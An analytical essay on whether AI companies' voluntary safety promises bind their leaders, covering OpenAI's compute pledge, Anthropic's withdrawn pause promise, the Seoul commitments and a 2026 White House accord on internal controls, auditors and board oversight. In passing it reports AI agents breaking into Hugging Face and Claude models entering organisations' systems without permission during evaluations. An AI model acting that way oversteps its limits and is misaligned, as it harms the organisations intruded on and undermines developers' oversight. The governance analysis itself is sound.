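Whistleblower laws can help a warning get out, but they don't oblige a chief executive to act on it. Much of what the public knows about how frontier developers will handle danger comes from their voluntary promises. In September 2026 the companies' leaders made several more, first in an exchange about slowing down and then in an accord signed at the White House.

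### When a promise binds

A voluntary promise can restrain a leader if it is specific, if someone can check it, and if breaking it costs something. Suppose a company would gain *B* by breaking a promise, outsiders would notice with probability *p*, and being caught would cost *C* in lost staff, customers or political goodwill. A leader who considers only the company's interests will keep the promise when

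*p* × *C* > *B*

If breaking a promise saves a company $1 billion and the chance of anyone noticing is one in five, getting caught has to cost more than $5 billion to make keeping the promise worthwhile. Vague wording lowers that chance because the company can deny that it broke anything, and secrecy lowers it too.

Some leaders will keep a promise because they believe in it, even when breaking it would benefit them more. But outsiders can't easily tell who those leaders are, and a company's leader or circumstances may change.

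### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI said it was dedicating 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to its superalignment team over four years. The promise didn't cover computing power secured later, so if OpenAI's total grew tenfold by 2027, the promised amount would be 2% of it. OpenAI also didn't say how it would spread the amount over the four years.

Only people inside the company could check whether OpenAI kept the promise. In May 2024, as OpenAI was disbanding the team, Fortune reported that the team had never received close to 20%, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work.

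The broken promise brought OpenAI some bad publicity and contributed to the departure of Leike, who joined Anthropic. Investors still valued OpenAI at $157 billion that October, about twice its valuation in February's share sale.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was more demanding. It sorted models into safety levels, each with its own required safeguards. Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if capabilities grew faster than it could put the safeguards in place. The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but it did not need the trust's consent.

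The policy led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025, because the company could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. But about a week before announcing those safeguards, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard they had to meet, so that the standard no longer covered attempts by some employees to steal a model. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, noticed and publicised the change.

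In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development even if competitors did not. TIME reported that under the new policy the company would delay development only if it considered itself the leader of the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told the magazine that stopping alone would not have helped anyone while competitors went ahead. The new policy also added regular Risk Reports, which gave outsiders more information.

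Kaplan's argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it just as well in 2023, when it already had competitors. A promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one as competition intensified. It did so openly, which is better than quietly breaking its word. The withdrawal drew criticism, but there was no sign that it hurt Anthropic financially. Nine months later, the company raised a record sum in its listing.

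### What companies signed in Seoul

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

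It was easy to check whether companies met the deadline, and about a dozen of the twenty published a framework. xAI released a draft on the day the Paris summit opened and said it would revise the draft within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed when xAI missed that deadline in May 2025. xAI published the final version in August. The delay had no obvious effect on investors, who put $10 billion of debt and equity into xAI that summer.

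Google was criticised over a vaguer part of the commitments, on transparency. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published details of its safety tests only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its commitments, and Google replied that it was honouring them. Neither side could prove its case because the commitments set no deadline for publication.

The promise not to develop a dangerous model is harder still to test. Each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether its model has crossed them, so a company that never stops might have safe models or lenient thresholds. Because of the Seoul text, companies did write frameworks that could be graded, though Stelling and colleagues found them mostly poor.

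### "Dario is right"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, Dario Amodei wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," adding that progress would still seem fast. He had dismissed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause as premature. Studying the risks of that era's models, he argued, was like learning human psychology from bacteria (paraphrased in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). He changed his mind because AI systems were now helping to build their successors across the industry, including at Anthropic, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

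The other leaders responded quickly, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Altman agreed, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis said the direction was right but the details still needed work. Such public agreement is unusual among these rivals, but none of their replies committed a company to slower progress.

The four men also differ in how far they could act on what they said. Nobody can dismiss Musk, so he could slow development of the Grok models and keep his job. Hassabis would need Sundar Pichai's support. Altman and Amodei have boards that could in principle back them, but their investors expect rapid growth.

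Amodei thinks the industry should slow down together. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will not slow down alone. He also says that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. On this reading, Anthropic was telling investors by October that it had to achieve the same development that had alarmed Amodei in September. The two positions are consistent if Amodei thinks that everyone should slow down and that Anthropic must keep up until they do. But a promise to slow down if others do does not constrain Anthropic while its rivals are also waiting.

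Coordination has other obstacles. Amodei thinks that democracies can slow down only so far without losing their lead over China and that a stronger global agreement is unlikely. An agreement between competitors to hold back their products might also break antitrust law unless the government approved it.

However, a developer can evidently withstand pausing alone for a short time. OpenAI had paused frontier training only a month earlier, and it still released GPT-6 Astra in September. A year-long pause would be much riskier.

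In November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for legislation and lists voluntary steps Anthropic has taken towards them. Proposing legislation is sensible, because a law could remove developers' fear of being the only one to slow down.

### Letting the evaluators in

The September exchange produced one concrete promise. Amodei said Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees, and Altman committed OpenAI to doing the same. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, writes that the access covers Anthropic's safety practices.

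Amodei gave a good reason for this. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but he admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator who works inside the company can look for what the company left out.

Recent incidents support him. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems without permission. Anthropic already had the evidence in its files, but apparently searched them only because of another company's disclosure. According to Koch, Turner and Scorah, at least one further incident at OpenAI stayed secret for weeks until outside investigators found it. Altman responded to criticism of the delays by saying that "we have not been as fast as we would have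 liked".

The best-documented example of outside access, METR and Redwood Research's study of the Hugging Face break-in, came before the promise and covered only one week in July. Permanent access should be much better, because evaluators would not have to wait for an incident or accept the company's choice of dates. By late October, on Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's prospectus still committed the company to embedded evaluators, although the company was less willing to slow down.

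A promise of "employee-level access" leaves a lot to negotiate. Access varies widely among employees, and a research manager's would be far more useful to evaluators than a salesperson's. Evaluators also need to know whether they can publish criticism without permission and whether the company can end the arrangement if it dislikes their findings. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that an independent evaluator should be neither paid by the company nor answerable to it, even when working in its building.

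Even ideal access would not give evaluators power over a release. At most developers, Rosenbacke and colleagues write, an outsider can "ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything". Evaluators' findings could still help a board. If METR sent its findings to Altman and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee at the same time, the directors would have a source of information that he does not control. Staff would also have to feel free to talk to the evaluators, which may be harder now that OpenAI has dismissed Tomek Korbak, its contact with METR.

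### The accord of 29 September

Seventeen days after Amodei's essay appeared, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump, who had begun calling AI in general "super intelligence". Mark Zuckerberg came up with the idea. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, recounts reports that Zuckerberg discussed it with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for China's president, and then circulated a draft. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, helped win support for the accord.

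The signatories were Amodei, Huang, Musk, Pichai, Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Altman was at OpenAI's developer conference in San Francisco that day. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch, but neither company signed.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

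1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

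The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. None of the accord's four layers includes a provision to slow down, which was Amodei's main request.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal* (2026). Unlike a constitution, which courts can enforce against the people who govern under it, the accord has no penalties. It also had no timetable at first.

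The accord's fourth layer could matter most for control over chief executives. A board committee would hear regularly from people whose job is to find problems, whereas OpenAI's directors in 2023 depended on two executives for that information. But the accord doesn't change who elects the directors, so Musk and Zuckerberg, the accord's chief author, could still replace committee members who upset them.

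### The first deadlines

On 3 December the White House published dates that the six companies had agreed with its AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
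- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

With none of these dates yet past, the companies' existing arrangements are the best guide to how much each will have to change.

| Company | Relevant steps so far | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A Foundation committee that can halt releases; an outside review of one incident; a promise of permanent access for evaluators | The OpenAI Foundation's board |
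| Anthropic | A board committee on safety and risk; Risk Reports; a promise of permanent access for evaluators | The trust chooses four of seven, the founders can choose three |
| Google | A published safety framework | Page and Brin can, through their votes in Alphabet |
| Meta | A published safety framework; disclosure of a testing incident in 2026 | Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX | The framework xAI published in 2025 | Musk |
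| Nvidia | A published risk framework | Its shareholders, with one vote per share |

OpenAI and Anthropic could meet much of the accord by relabelling what they already have. The other four probably have more to do, at least formally. Nvidia is an odd fit because it mainly sells chips to the other five. It will need to decide what an auditor of its own models should examine.

The deadlines make the accord easier to check. By New Year's Day a journalist can ask each company for its auditor's name, and a refusal would be informative. But a company can satisfy the wording just by signing a contract with an auditor. The accord doesn't specify when the auditor must finish, what it may see or whether anyone will publish its findings. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, so all six could have standards "in place" that provide quite different levels of safety.

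The accord has no penalties, but breaking it might still have consequences. All the signatories except OpenAI are part of listed companies, so a false claim to have hired an auditor could lead to an expensive shareholder suit, while a weak audit would probably cost nothing. The task force has also told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Companies that want federal contracts have reason to take this seriously, but officials can choose how to respond to a failure, and the public has no right to enforce anything.

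### A first step towards law, or a substitute for it

Zuckerberg said of the accord that "this is a start", and promises have become law before. Banking supervision began by agreement among the banks and was only later written into law. Rosenbacke and colleagues found that almost all of fifty older safeguards, from referees to stock-exchange trading halts, began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. They propose the same sequence for AI. A developer would publish who can stop its systems, then give an outsider that power by contract, and finally a legislature would make the arrangement compulsory.

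This history is encouraging but selective. It covers safeguards that people remember and leaves out most of the voluntary rules that companies adopted and then forgot, so it can't show how often a first step leads to a second.

Developers promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and by January 2026 California law required large developers to publish them and set fines for violating them. The promise made the law easier to pass, because companies could hardly call the duty unworkable when they had already accepted it. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also built on voluntary commitments, from 15 companies, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). But the AGORA database of AI policy now lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January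 2025, which he could do without a vote in Congress.

The opposite worry is that the accord gives politicians a reason not to legislate. When announcing it, Trump said that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that his vice-president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. Koch, Turner and Scorah argue that under self-policing a company "shares only what it wants and hides the rest". A text drafted by one of the chief executives it covers may also become the starting point for any later bill, and legislators would then have to argue for each addition.

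The accord could lead to binding rules or take their place. Its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make them binding. On the evidence so far, the bigger danger in Washington is that promises will replace law while the administration prefers self-policing. State governments have been more willing to make promises binding, as California did in its frontier law and two attorneys general did in the terms they negotiated with OpenAI.

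If the auditors' findings become public, lawmakers will know which controls the companies found practical and which they neglected. They could then write a law that requires the practical controls and corrects the neglect of the others. If the findings go only to management and the board, Congress will have to rely on the companies' own account of how well the accord is working.
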